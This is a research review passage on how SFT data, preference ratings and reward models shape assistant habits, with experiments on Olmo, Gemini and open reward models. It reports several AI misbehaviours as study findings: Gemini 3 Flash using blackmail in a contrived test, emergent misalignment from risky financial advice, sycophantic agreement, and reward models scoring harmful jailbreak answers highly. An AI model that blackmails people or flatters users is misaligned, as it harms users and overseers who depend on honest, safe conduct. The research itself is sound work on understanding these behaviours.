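Refusal was the exception, because filtering reduced it and training on code did not increase it. Adding the top 25 percent of suspected refusal examples to the coding problems brought refusal back, so particular examples clearly make a difference for this behaviour.

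The ranking methods might have been poor, so the researchers tested them on a case with a known cause. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on the mixture caused emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow harmful material gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. The researchers then used each method to remove 6,000 of the 12,000 examples.

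| Method of removal | Financial examples removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation changes | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| AI judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |

The judge and the probe clearly can find a harmful source when there is one. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* that filtering by score could substantially strengthen or weaken emergent misalignment. But these are easier cases. Half of the mixture was harmful, and all the harmful examples concerned finance, so a method could succeed by recognising the topic. The control does not show that the same methods would find a few dozen subtle examples scattered through ordinary assistant text.

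### Diffuse teaching or a ready-made character

Rosser, Lee and colleagues offer two explanations. According to the diffuse explanation, the model learns a little of the behaviour from nearly every SFT example. According to the character explanation, the model already has one or more assistant characters, each with its own habits, and SFT mainly makes it write as one of them. This second explanation resembles Marks, Lindsey and Olah's persona account.

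A character could bring in a habit that the fine-tuning examples lack. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a mid-trained model writes as an assistant 15 percent of the time, and that the assistant uses bold in 80 percent of its answers while the model's other voices use it in 5 percent. Overall, the model uses bold about 16 percent of the time. If training on code raises the assistant's share to 95 percent and changes nothing else, that rate rises to about 76 percent, even if none of the code examples contains bold text.

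To test the character explanation, the researchers looked for the behaviours in the mid-trained model. It gave a usable assistant-style answer only 14.5 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for their fine-tuned version and 98 percent for the published SFT model. When they counted only the usable answers, or started the model's reasoning with "Okay,", its behaviour moved toward that of the fine-tuned version on all seven measures. The difference disappeared for some behaviours, but a clear gap remained for bold text, refusal and validation of feelings, the three that training on code had produced weakly or not at all.

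They also cut off answers from the published SFT model just before a behaviour appeared and had both models continue them. The mid-trained model showed most of the behaviours in this test too, but validation of feelings and refusal seemed to come from SFT itself. Filtering worked on refusal but not on validation of feelings, so it may not remove a behaviour even when SFT taught it.

Evidence from DPO, another stage of training, supports the diffuse explanation. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports an attempt to filter out the DPO examples that cause sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong. In earlier work, removing 30,000 examples with the same method had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63 percent. Removing 60,000 did not reduce sycophancy, and the paper concludes that the cause is spread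 through the data. But filtering could also fail if DPO strengthened an agreeable character that the model already had, so this result alone does not show which explanation is correct.

### Objections to the filtering experiment

Much of the character explanation depends on what Olmo had learned before SFT. Its mid-training data included Tulu 3, an instruction dataset that its developers later adapted for the SFT set. An assistant character in the mid-trained model could therefore have come from assistant text, and removing examples from SFT would not remove the earlier copies. The experiment shows that the final SFT examples are not the only source of these habits, but not that ordinary pretraining text contains them.

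For that reason, Rosser, Lee and colleagues repeated some of the tests on the checkpoint from before mid-training. That model gave usable assistant answers only 0.6 percent of the time, and starting its answers with "Okay," did not help. After four times as much fine-tuning as the mid-trained model had received, it behaved as a coherent assistant with mostly the same habits. Filtering worked somewhat better than it had on the mid-trained model, especially for validation of feelings when the researchers removed 10 percent of the examples, but it was still weaker than they expected. Training on code alone also reproduced less of the full model's behaviour than it had with mid-training. Both changes suggest that mid-training had supplied part of the character.

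The experiment was also small. The fine-tuned model gave a usable answer only about half the time, and models that scored lower on a behaviour often scored lower as assistants too, so a drop in a behaviour could mean that a model had become a worse assistant. With only 100 questions per behaviour, small effects of filtering would also be hard to detect.

The result for bold text is the least certain. A commenter on the post ran a quick replication with Claude's help and found that deleting the markers did reduce bold text, if the deletion covered the right data and not only the coding examples. In the replication, the mid-trained model used bold in 69 percent of its answers with a chat template, compared with 29 percent in the original experiment. The two experiments may have used different questions, and the commenter warned that the replication could be wrong in subtle ways. If the higher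 figure is right, the habit was largely present before SFT, as the character explanation predicts, but deleting the markers can still weaken it.

### Replacing answers instead of removing them

Researchers at Google DeepMind studied the same problem in Gemini. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an earlier paper from the same lab, found that versions of Gemini with only pretraining and SFT scored much like the production models on a range of safety tests. That result makes SFT a sensible place to look for the source of Gemini's habits, though the researchers do not extend it to other model families.

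In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* examined three behaviors of Gemini 3 Flash. The model sometimes doubts that the year is 2026, uses blackmail in a contrived test scenario, and writes in a distressed tone after a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong. The researchers took 10,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT data and fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on them in several separate runs. The prompts stayed the same, but the answers were Olmo's originals in one run and came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1 in the others.

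The date doubts and the blackmail persisted when the model trained on Gemini's answers, but not when it trained on other models' answers. Because the prompts were identical, the difference must have come from the answers. The distressed tone decreased with all four sets of answers and depended little on which model had written them. The researchers think this tone comes from something specific to Google's own SFT prompts or the answers to them.

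The researchers then changed the answers to selected prompts. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, an answer mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for those cases and Olmo's for the rest was enough to produce the date doubts, while using Olmo's for those cases and Gemini's for the rest prevented them. Yet when they used Gemini's answers throughout and dropped the 734 prompts, the doubts hardly changed. The same pattern held for blackmail and the 540 cases in which an answer involved roleplay.

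This is probably because deletion leaves the model with no example of what to do in those situations, so it generalises from the thousands of Gemini answers that remain, whereas a replacement answer trains it to do something else. If so, deleting bold markers should work better than deleting whole examples, because the model still trains on the answer without the bold. The commenter's result fits that prediction, but the original result does not.

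The Gemini experiments are also evidence against the simplest form of the character explanation. If SFT selected a single Gemini character, the three habits should appear and disappear together, but the distressed tone behaved differently from the other two. When the researchers mixed Gemini's and Olmo's answers at random, the date doubts increased smoothly with the share of Gemini answers. Either diffuse teaching or a gradual shift toward a character could produce this pattern, and Google DeepMind treats it as only mild evidence for the character explanation. Subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a teacher's traits from unrelated text, is a less likely cause because it normally requires the teacher and student to start from the same initial weights, and these two did not.

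These results suggest that replacing the 3,053 core lighthouse stories would be a better experiment than deleting them. Researchers could keep the prompts, pair them with stories set elsewhere, and train Olmo again. If the lighthouses disappeared after replacement but not after deletion, the answers to those prompts would be enough to control the habit, even though other examples could sustain it when those answers were removed.

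## Preference data: what raters see and what they favour

Unlike SFT, preference training uses comparisons, so a model's habits can come from the prompts and answers raters see as well as the choices they make.

### How developers make a preference record

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe how Nvidia built a public dataset of about 40,000 comparisons. They took prompts from WildChat and a similar collection, ShareGPT, and removed potentially unsafe tasks. Two different models, from a pool of 17, then answered each prompt. The choice of prompts limits which habits raters can judge. For example, a dataset with few open requests for stories gives raters few chances to reject a character name that models use often.

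Three to five people compared each pair of answers. They chose one of six ratings, from "much better" for the first answer to "much better" for the second, and wrote a sentence or two to justify the choice. They could reject both answers as invalid, but they could not declare a tie, so a rater who saw no difference in quality still had to pick one and might have chosen it for its tone, length or familiarity.

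Developers introduce some preferences on purpose, through the guidelines they give raters. For programming tasks, Wang and colleagues asked raters to check whether the code had enough comments and followed an established style. A model trained on these raters' choices may therefore comment its code heavily.

The cleaning rules can also discard disagreement among raters. For each pair, the researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most closely, averaged them and rounded the result. If even those three differed by more than two points, they dropped the pair, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something important. Suppose five people rate two stories −2, −2, 1, 2 and 2, where negative numbers favour the first story. The three closest ratings are 1, 2 and 2, so the final label is 2, and the two votes for the first story have no effect on it. If only three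 people had rated the pair, at −2, 1 and 2, the researchers would have dropped it.

This filter is a sensible way to remove mistakes about facts or code, but for stories and jokes it also removes much of the evidence that readers have different tastes. It partly explains why the raters' reported agreement is so high, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### Why missing options matter

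Preference training usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater chooses answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Suppose a user writes about a bereavement, and some people would like an answer that draws on their faith. The reward might include a term w × f, where f is 1 for an answer that mentions faith and 0 for one that does not. If both candidates are secular, the term is zero for both, so raters' choices carry no information about w, however many such comparisons are collected.

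Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how often such options are missing. They first surveyed people on 60 everyday prompts, including requests for recommendations, a wedding toast and personal advice. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of the prompts and chose one of four short answers to each. One was the default answer from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the researchers selected the other three to express different values.

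For 70 percent of the prompts, the answers varied along one of two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion, family and authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as tolerance and political participation. A choice scored 0 if the answer was at the traditional or survival end, 0.5 if it was balanced and 1 if it was at the opposite end. Each person's score on a scale was the average of their choices.

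The researchers also had 21 models answer the prompts freely, 20 times each, and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the same scales. People's scores varied widely within every country, but the models' English answers were almost all secular-rational and self-expressive on average. Zhang and colleagues found that 59 percent of the people scored lower than all 21 models on at least one scale. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and some gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi.

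The 41 percent figure excludes every case where someone chose the default Llama answer. Americans chose it 61 percent of the time and Indians 35 percent, so the exclusion removes many choices in which people agreed with a typical model. Zhang and colleagues left these cases out because the default answer usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, which often put two of the four options at that end of the scale. Including them shifted scores toward self-expression, but many people in every country still scored in the survival half. The exclusion also leaves the average American with only five or six scored choices across both scales, so chance could explain much of the spread between individuals.

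The evidence on candidate sets does not depend on those scores. Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers at a time from each model, the most that raters usually see. On average across models, only 15 percent of these sets included a traditional answer and 30 percent a survival-oriented one. They also report that 60 to 80 percent of sets lacked one or the other type, although the averages imply that 85 percent lacked a traditional answer and 70 percent lacked a survival-oriented one.

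Drawing four independent answers does little to improve coverage. If each answer had a 4 percent chance of being traditional, a set of four would include at least one traditional answer only 15 percent of the time (1 − 0.96⁴). Raising the temperature did not consistently help either.

Asking for four responses that "represent diverse values" in a single prompt worked much better. The earlier answers then become part of the text the model is continuing, which makes another answer of the same kind less likely. Coverage rose from 15 to 60 percent for traditional answers and from 30 to 53 percent for survival-oriented ones, although the prompt mentioned neither. The models could write such answers but rarely did so by default.

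### What a consistent rater can teach

To test whether better coverage helps a model learn, Zhang and colleagues replaced the human raters with a GPT-4o judge that always favoured one chosen value. They took prompts from PRISM, a public dataset of conversations that often concern values or controversial subjects, and prepared three sets of candidate answers. They trained Llama models on the judge's choices, then had the same judge compare the trained models' answers with those of the original model. A win rate of 50 percent means training had no overall effect on the value.

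The table gives the win rates for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model after SFT and DPO.

| Value the judge favoured | Separate samples from one model | Separate samples from 21 models | Varied answers from a single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Even a judge that always favoured traditional answers could not make the model more traditional when the candidates were ordinary samples from one model. Varied answers from one model worked better than separate samples from 21 models. With another training method, however, the samples from 21 models raised the win rate for survival values to as much as 65 percent, so Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that standard methods cannot learn these values from ordinary candidates is a little too strong.

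The same limit applies to names and settings, because a choice between two lighthouse stories provides no evidence against lighthouses. Preference data can therefore leave in place a habit that the model learned earlier or shares with the models that wrote the candidates. A prompt that asks for diverse values might not fix this, since four stories could express different values and still all be about Elias.

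### Who the raters are and what they are asked to do

Zhang and colleagues used the single-prompt method to build a new dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. A data-labelling company paid the raters $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. They were instructed to "rely solely on your own opinion and personal preferences".

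For *HelpSteer* (2023), an earlier Nvidia dataset, about 200 raters in the United States scored individual answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Their guidelines defined each quality and every level of the rating scale. Given two answers, the same person could reasonably favour one under these guidelines and the other under Community Alignment's instructions.

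Even a deliberate effort to recruit a broad group of raters can produce a skewed one. About 77 percent of Community Alignment's American raters had completed post-secondary education. In India, 69 percent of raters were men and 74 percent were under 35. Every rater needed some English, and people over 55 needed help with the software by video call. Zhang and colleagues ran a second round of recruitment and created subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance education.

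Older datasets often depend on far fewer people. Anthropic's HH dataset, from 2022, has 169,352 comparisons by 115 raters, 28 of whom contributed most of the data. If those 28 shared a taste for a certain tone, thousands of comparisons would reflect it. Outside researchers can rarely check for this, because few public datasets identify the rater behind each choice. *BA-DPO* (2026) describes one exception, MultiPref, in which four of 227 identified raters judged each comparison.

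Members of the public also act as raters on compar:IA, a French government website for comparing chatbots. *compar:IA* (2026) warns that an answer's style and opening words can influence votes, and that users may favour a model because it responds faster. Votes could then favour a fast model's habits because of its speed rather than its text.

Such influences can affect experts too. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers compare legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers' choices matched the intended order about 67 percent of the time. Some mismatches may have been good judgements about documents that did not turn out as intended, but features unrelated to quality may have influenced others.

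### Typicality bias

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that raters generally share a typicality bias, a tendency to favour familiar, predictable text when other merits are equal. The paper bases this on psychological research showing that people tend to like things they have encountered before (the mere-exposure effect) and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

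The paper adds this tendency to the reward as a separate term:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, and r is the reward that explains the raters' choices. The answer's real usefulness is r_true, and ε(x) is noise that depends only on the prompt. A base model gives the answer probability π_ref(y | x), which serves as a measure of how typical it is. If α is positive, raters favour the more typical of two equally useful answers, and RLHF tends to concentrate the model on answers to which the base model already gave high probability.

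To estimate α, the researchers paired HelpSteer answers that responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness scores, which gave 6,874 pairs. They measured each answer's typicality by its average log-probability per token under two base models, then tested whether typicality predicted which answer had the higher helpfulness score. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, both with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical than the other had about a 59 percent chance of being rated more helpful, compared with 50 percent for equally typical answers. A second analysis used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, which gave estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

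The equation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but the estimates use the average per token. One standard deviation is about 0.6 per token, which adds up to a difference of 60 between two 100-token answers. With a weight of 0.57, a difference that large would make the more typical answer win virtually every time, not 59 percent of the time. For answers of that length, the weight in the equation should be about 0.006. Using 0.57 there would greatly exaggerate the effect of the bias, though its direction would stay the same.

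### Other explanations for the typicality weight

Two equally correct answers can still differ in quality. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that helpfulness in the original HelpSteer data correlated at 0.85 with correctness and 0.63 with coherence. Correctness therefore leaves more than a quarter of the variation in helpfulness unexplained. A rambling or ungrammatical answer is less probable under a base model and less useful to a reader, so raters' ordinary dislike of bad writing could look like typicality bias. HelpSteer's coherence scores would make this easy to test, but *Verbalized Sampling* adjusts only for correctness.

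Length could also account for part of the weight. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) found in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* that short texts can seem unpredictable merely because they are short. The first few tokens are the hardest to predict, and they make up more of the average in a short text. Placing the prompt before the text reduces this problem, and *Verbalized Sampling* does use a probability that depends on the prompt. But its analysis does not control for length, and HelpSteer's raters gave somewhat higher helpfulness scores to more verbose answers (correlation 0.26).

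Nik Khah and Bahreini held length constant when they tested AI judges on pairs of very short stories. The judges were 7-billion-parameter models from two families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at successive stages of training. When asked which story was better, the final OLMo-2 model was about 7 percentage points more likely to choose a story for each one-unit increase in its average log-probability per token. The human estimate of 0.57 corresponds to about 14 points. The OLMo-2 result was statistically compatible with no effect, and Zephyr's final model leaned toward the less predictable story.

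Post-training also did little to increase the judges' preference for predictable stories. The study's best estimate of the increase was less than one percentage point for every trained judge, although the data could not rule out an increase of about 5 points for the pairs that differed most. Training did make the judges more sensitive to length. Small AI judges are a poor substitute for people, so these results do not refute typicality bias in human raters, but they suggest that the bias may be weaker when developers use AI judges to create preference data.

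*Verbalized Sampling* also runs a check with five base models and four preference datasets. The base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 52 to 62 percent of pairs. This is consistent with typicality bias, but we would also expect it if good answers tend to be more natural. GPT-4, rather than people, made the choices in one of the datasets, UltraFeedback.

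Even if typicality bias is real, it may not explain why a model defaults to a name such as Elara. The name is rare in Olmo 3's pretraining fiction, so it would probably be less typical under a base model than a common name. Raters with this bias would then push the model away from Elara, unless mid-training on assistant text had already made the name likely. The bias better explains conventional plots and stock phrases, which are already probable under a base model.

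### What people ask for and what they reward

Raters may not know which features influence them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied this in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, using the original human ratings from PRISM. Before using any chatbot in the study, 1,396 participants rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety. They then scored 29,347 answers from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100.

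The researchers compared answers to the same prompt and adjusted for which model wrote them and for other measured features. Length had the strongest association with the scores, although the survey had not asked about it. Answers one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher. The same increase in lists and headings added 1.93 points, and more refusal or disclaimer language reduced the score by 2.14. Cautious phrases, which the researchers used as a rough measure of safety, made almost no difference.

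These are associations, not experimental results. Half the answers had 57 words or fewer, so a longer one may often have contained more useful information. Participants also tended to see longer answers as more factual and covering more viewpoints. Rewarding length could be a reasonable way to reward substance here, but a model trained on the scores could learn to add words without adding information.

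Participants who said a quality was important did not, on average, give more weight in their ratings to the textual feature the researchers had chosen to represent it. But they did tend to give higher scores to models that other participants had rated highly for that quality. The textual measures may have been poor. Relevance to the prompt, for instance, had little connection with how helpful participants found an answer. Chen and colleagues therefore do not conclude that people misunderstand their own wishes.

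Direct comments about length were more informative. The researchers searched participants' written feedback and found that 7 percent had asked for shorter answers at least once and 24 percent for longer ones. The search missed many indirect requests, so the true shares are probably higher. Participants who asked for shorter answers more often in other conversations gave less weight to length. If the relationship is linear, however, someone would have to ask for brevity in nearly every conversation before longer answers stopped scoring higher.

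Participants' stated reasons for their choices were less useful for detecting an effect of length. These reasons closely matched the qualities participants saw in an answer, such as helpfulness, but were only weakly related to its measured features. The short justifications that developers collect with preference data could have the same problem. A rater might truthfully write that an answer was more informative without noticing that its length had created that impression.

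The effect of length varies between datasets. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest tendency to favour longer answers. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness was only 0.06, down from 0.26 in the original HelpSteer. The two datasets differ in several ways, so we can't attribute the drop to one change, but it shows that helpfulness ratings don't always strongly favour length.

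AI judges can add a length preference that human raters do not share. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared AI judges with human raters in several languages. When people considered two answers equally good but the AI judge did not, the judge chose the longer one 68.7 percent of the time. The figure ranged from 53.6 percent in Yoruba to 79.4 percent in Spanish.

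## Reward models: what the score picks up besides quality

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model by adding a layer that outputs one number for a whole answer. That number is affected by the raters' tastes, the way training combines their choices, and the underlying language model.

### From choices to a score

The Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between two answers' rewards into the probability that a rater chooses one over the other. Solving it for the difference gives

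r(A) − r(B) = ln[P / (1 − P)]

where P is the share of raters who choose A. If 55 percent of raters prefer A, the fitted gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. It would be 1.10 at 75 percent and 2.20 at 90 percent. Only the gaps have meaning, because adding the same number to every score for a prompt changes none of the predictions.

Training minimises −log P(preferred over rejected), averaged over all comparisons. If 55 raters choose A and 45 choose B, the loss is lowest when A scores about 0.20 higher than B. A larger gap would fit the 55 choices better but the other 45 worse. In this simple case, a slight preference among raters produces only a small difference in score.

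Majority voting widens the fitted gap. Suppose three raters judge each pair, each has a 55 percent chance of choosing A, and the developer keeps only the majority's choice. A then wins 57.5 percent of the time, and the gap rises to 0.30. If 100 raters split 55 to 45 on a single pair, the dataset would record only a win for A, and the loss would put no limit on the gap.

### Pooling people who disagree

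A 55–45 split can come from people who hardly care which answer they get or from two camps with strong, opposite views. The fitted gap between the two answers' scores is 0.20 in both cases.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives an earlier theoretical account of what this pooling does. Hidden context is its term for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's income. In one example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college, and most of its users come from well-off families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. If 80 percent of users feel that way, mentioning the grant lowers an answer's reward by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39 points. The penalty is the same whether the other 20 percent find the information mildly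 useful or cannot afford college without the grant.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average probability of beating another. They also proved that no method can always recover an answer's average benefit from comparisons alone. The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average benefit when people's disagreement follows the same pattern for every answer, so pooling distorts the ranking mainly when some answers divide people more than others. Ignoring how strongly people feel also has an advantage, because it stops a small group with extreme preferences from dominating the score.

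For open requests, the Borda rule can favour a compromise that is nobody's first choice. Suppose there are three equal groups of readers, one liking horror best, one comedy and one romance. Each group puts a gentle tale second and is indifferent between the remaining two. The gentle tale then wins two thirds of its comparisons with each of the other stories, so its fitted reward is ln 2 (about 0.69) higher than theirs. A model trained to maximise this reward would write the gentle tale for everyone.

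Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested pooling on Anthropic's HH dataset, in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They gave reward models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick an assistant into harmful behaviour. The model trained on helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher 52.4 percent of the time, compared with 3.7 percent for the model trained on harmlessness and 25.1 percent for one trained on both. Using the low end of the range of scores that another model predicted for each answer reduced the rate to 13.4 percent and lowered accuracy on helpfulness by only two points.

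Strong disagreement is common in real preference data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined individual ratings in two public datasets. After setting aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, it found that raters disagreed about the better answer in 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. It then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Length played a part in 38 percent of the MultiPref sample and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 sample. Errors in the answers played a part in 14 and 24 percent, so most of the disagreement was about taste or about what the prompt meant.

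The reward models' scores mostly did not reflect disagreement among raters. A model that Zhang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings scored the two answers 1.57 points apart when raters agreed, and still 1.34 points apart when some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. Training on each rater's judgement separately made the gaps smaller, but also for pairs on which raters agreed, so the size of a gap was still a poor indicator of disagreement.

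### Features that accompany good answers

A reward model learns which answers raters preferred but not why. If careful answers often contain lists, a list helps predict which answer raters preferred, so training raises the reward for lists even if no rater cared about them. The reward model can then score an answer higher for a list that adds nothing. Length, technical vocabulary and flattery can raise the score in the same way.

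*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote answers to 100 questions to add more of it, then rewrote the results to remove it, so that both versions in each pair had been through a rewrite. Each pair was judged by three people, four reward models trained on the public Skywork preference data, and three general assistants.

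Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 percent of pairs. They chose the version with a list 89.5 percent of the time and the longer version 60.1 percent of the time. Disagreement was lowest for lists, at about 15 percent, because people also liked them, and it was above 50 percent for jargon and vagueness. The assistants chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75 to 85 percent of pairs, while people chose it about half the time. On average, the amount of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices.

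Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source in 2,500 of the Skywork comparisons. When only one of the two answers had a list, it was preferred 65.5 percent of the time. When only one had jargon, it was preferred 54.4 percent of the time, almost the same as in the 55 percent example. They conclude that reward models can amplify small imbalances in the data into strong preferences.

Part of that amplification arises because they counted which version scored higher and ignored by how much. If jargon alone explained the 54.4 percent, a correctly fitted reward model would add 0.18 to the score of the version with more jargon. In a pair that differed only in jargon, that version would then score higher every time, although people would choose it only 54.4 percent of the time. A high count can therefore come from a small, accurate weight on jargon. The count still matters for training, because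 an algorithm that maximizes the score can exploit any consistent advantage.

Retraining gives more direct evidence that the comparisons shape these preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, added the feature to the rejected answer and fine-tuned the reward models on the result. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, with the largest improvements for vagueness and jargon. But disagreement rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for sycophancy. The reward models had originally favoured lists about as often as people did and sycophancy less often, so the new examples made them favour both too rarely.

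Overcorrection also appears in newer reward models whose developers tried to remove the preference for length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on three kinds of answers to school mathematics problems: correct (about 170 words), correct but padded (about 480 words) and incorrect (about 180 words). An older model could not tell correct answers from incorrect ones at ordinary length but often chose the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models sometimes scored a short incorrect answer above a padded correct one.

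All five models also favoured confident answers and answers that agreed with the user. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one dropped by 22.6 percent on average. When the researchers added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that a reward model had scored correctly, the models scored the user's wrong answer highest between 24 and 63 percent of the time.

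Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward is related to the style of particular language models. They measured how much more probable each of 4,800 answers was under one language model than under a panel of others, and compared this with the answer's reward. The correlations were positive in some cases and negative in others, and averaged only about 0.1 in size, though some were between 0.2 and 0.4. They don't establish that style itself affects reward, because a model's style may partly reflect its quality. If style does affect reward, an assistant could earn a slightly higher reward by writing more like a particular model, and so pick up that model's habits without training on its text.

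### Values inherited from the model underneath

Skywork trained two reward models on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma 2 and the other on Meta's Llama 3.1. Given a prompt to name the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma version scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama version favored variants of "Freedom". The raters' choices cannot explain this difference, since they were the same for both models.

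*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines this difference in ten leading open reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. Half of the 54 prompts asked for the best thing in the world and half for the worst, always in one word so that the researchers could score every candidate answer instead of a sample. In the main comparison, the candidates came from word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One list contains agency words, which concern individual goals, such as "success" and "ability", and the other contains communion words, which concern relationships, such as "family" and "friends".

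For positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. The group averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d), so the groups still overlapped considerably.

A separate search scored every token that the two model families share. On average, five of the ten highest-scoring tokens for the Gemma-based models were communion words and none were agency words. The Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, so they favor agency only relative to the Gemma-based models. The ten reward models are also not fully independent, because three developers made eight of them.

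To find where the difference came from, Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that the language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 of the nouns. They found the same split in both the instruction-tuned versions and the versions released before post-training.

They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward. In theory, RLHF with a KL penalty can turn one model into another if the reward for each answer is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For a token with probability p in Gemma and q in Llama, the researchers used

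score = ½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

The first factor keeps tokens that neither model would write from dominating the list. A word with a probability of 5 percent in Gemma and 45 percent in Llama would score 0.25 × ln 9, or about 0.55. On the prompt about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest score of more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of different sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama 3, usually by a wider margin for larger models. This result concerns a single prompt, but it is unlikely to be an accident of one small model.

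Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the same data and settings. Over training on about 77,000 Skywork comparisons, the gap between them was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third and then stayed roughly constant without closing. The Gemma-based model came to give higher scores to agency words such as "choice", and the Llama-based model to communion words such as "families".

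The researchers repeated the training with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another collection, Unified Feedback. More data helped narrow the gap between Gemma and Llama, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and the source of the data made little difference. This figure may not apply to other models. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and its gap with the other two did not close after 100,000 comparisons. Two reward models from other developers still differed sharply after more than 630,000, but their training included a term meant to preserve the original language model's abilities, which may also have preserved its values.

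The training runs are strong evidence that the starting model matters, since nothing else differed between them. The evidence that pretraining is the source of the split is slightly weaker. The split was already present before post-training, but recent base models may have seen assistant text in pretraining or mid-training, and the study could not separate the influence of that text from the influence of ordinary writing.

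An assistant can therefore acquire a preference that comes from neither its own pretraining nor the raters. If a developer trains a Llama assistant with a reward model built on Gemma, the reward may favour words of communion because of what Gemma learned in pretraining. Someone who compared the assistant only with its own base model would correctly conclude that the preference appeared during post-training, but might wrongly attribute it to the preference data. Christian and colleagues did not train an assistant with their reward models, so the size of this effect on finished assistants is unknown. DPO avoids this route because it has no separate reward model.

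### AI judges as the source of preferences

Developers can also skip the trained reward model and have a finished assistant grade answers. In the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 Think, about a fifth of the prompts were general chat. Ettinger and colleagues had Qwen3 32B score each answer to these prompts from 0 to 1, sometimes without a reference answer. The reward then directly reflects the judge's preferences.

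Post-training makes a model's writing more uniform, so it might also make the model favour that kind of writing when it acts as a judge. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this by having models from the OLMo-2 and Zephyr families judge pairs of stories. The models' preference for predictable text grew little or not at all, while their own writing changed much more. The researchers collected 1,389 short stories from every stage of training and measured how predictable each one was to the other family's base model. After SFT, OLMo-2's stories were 9 percent less surprising per token, and Zephyr's were 25 percent less surprising. DPO did not add to this drop, but it made the stories more predictable to their own family's trained model.

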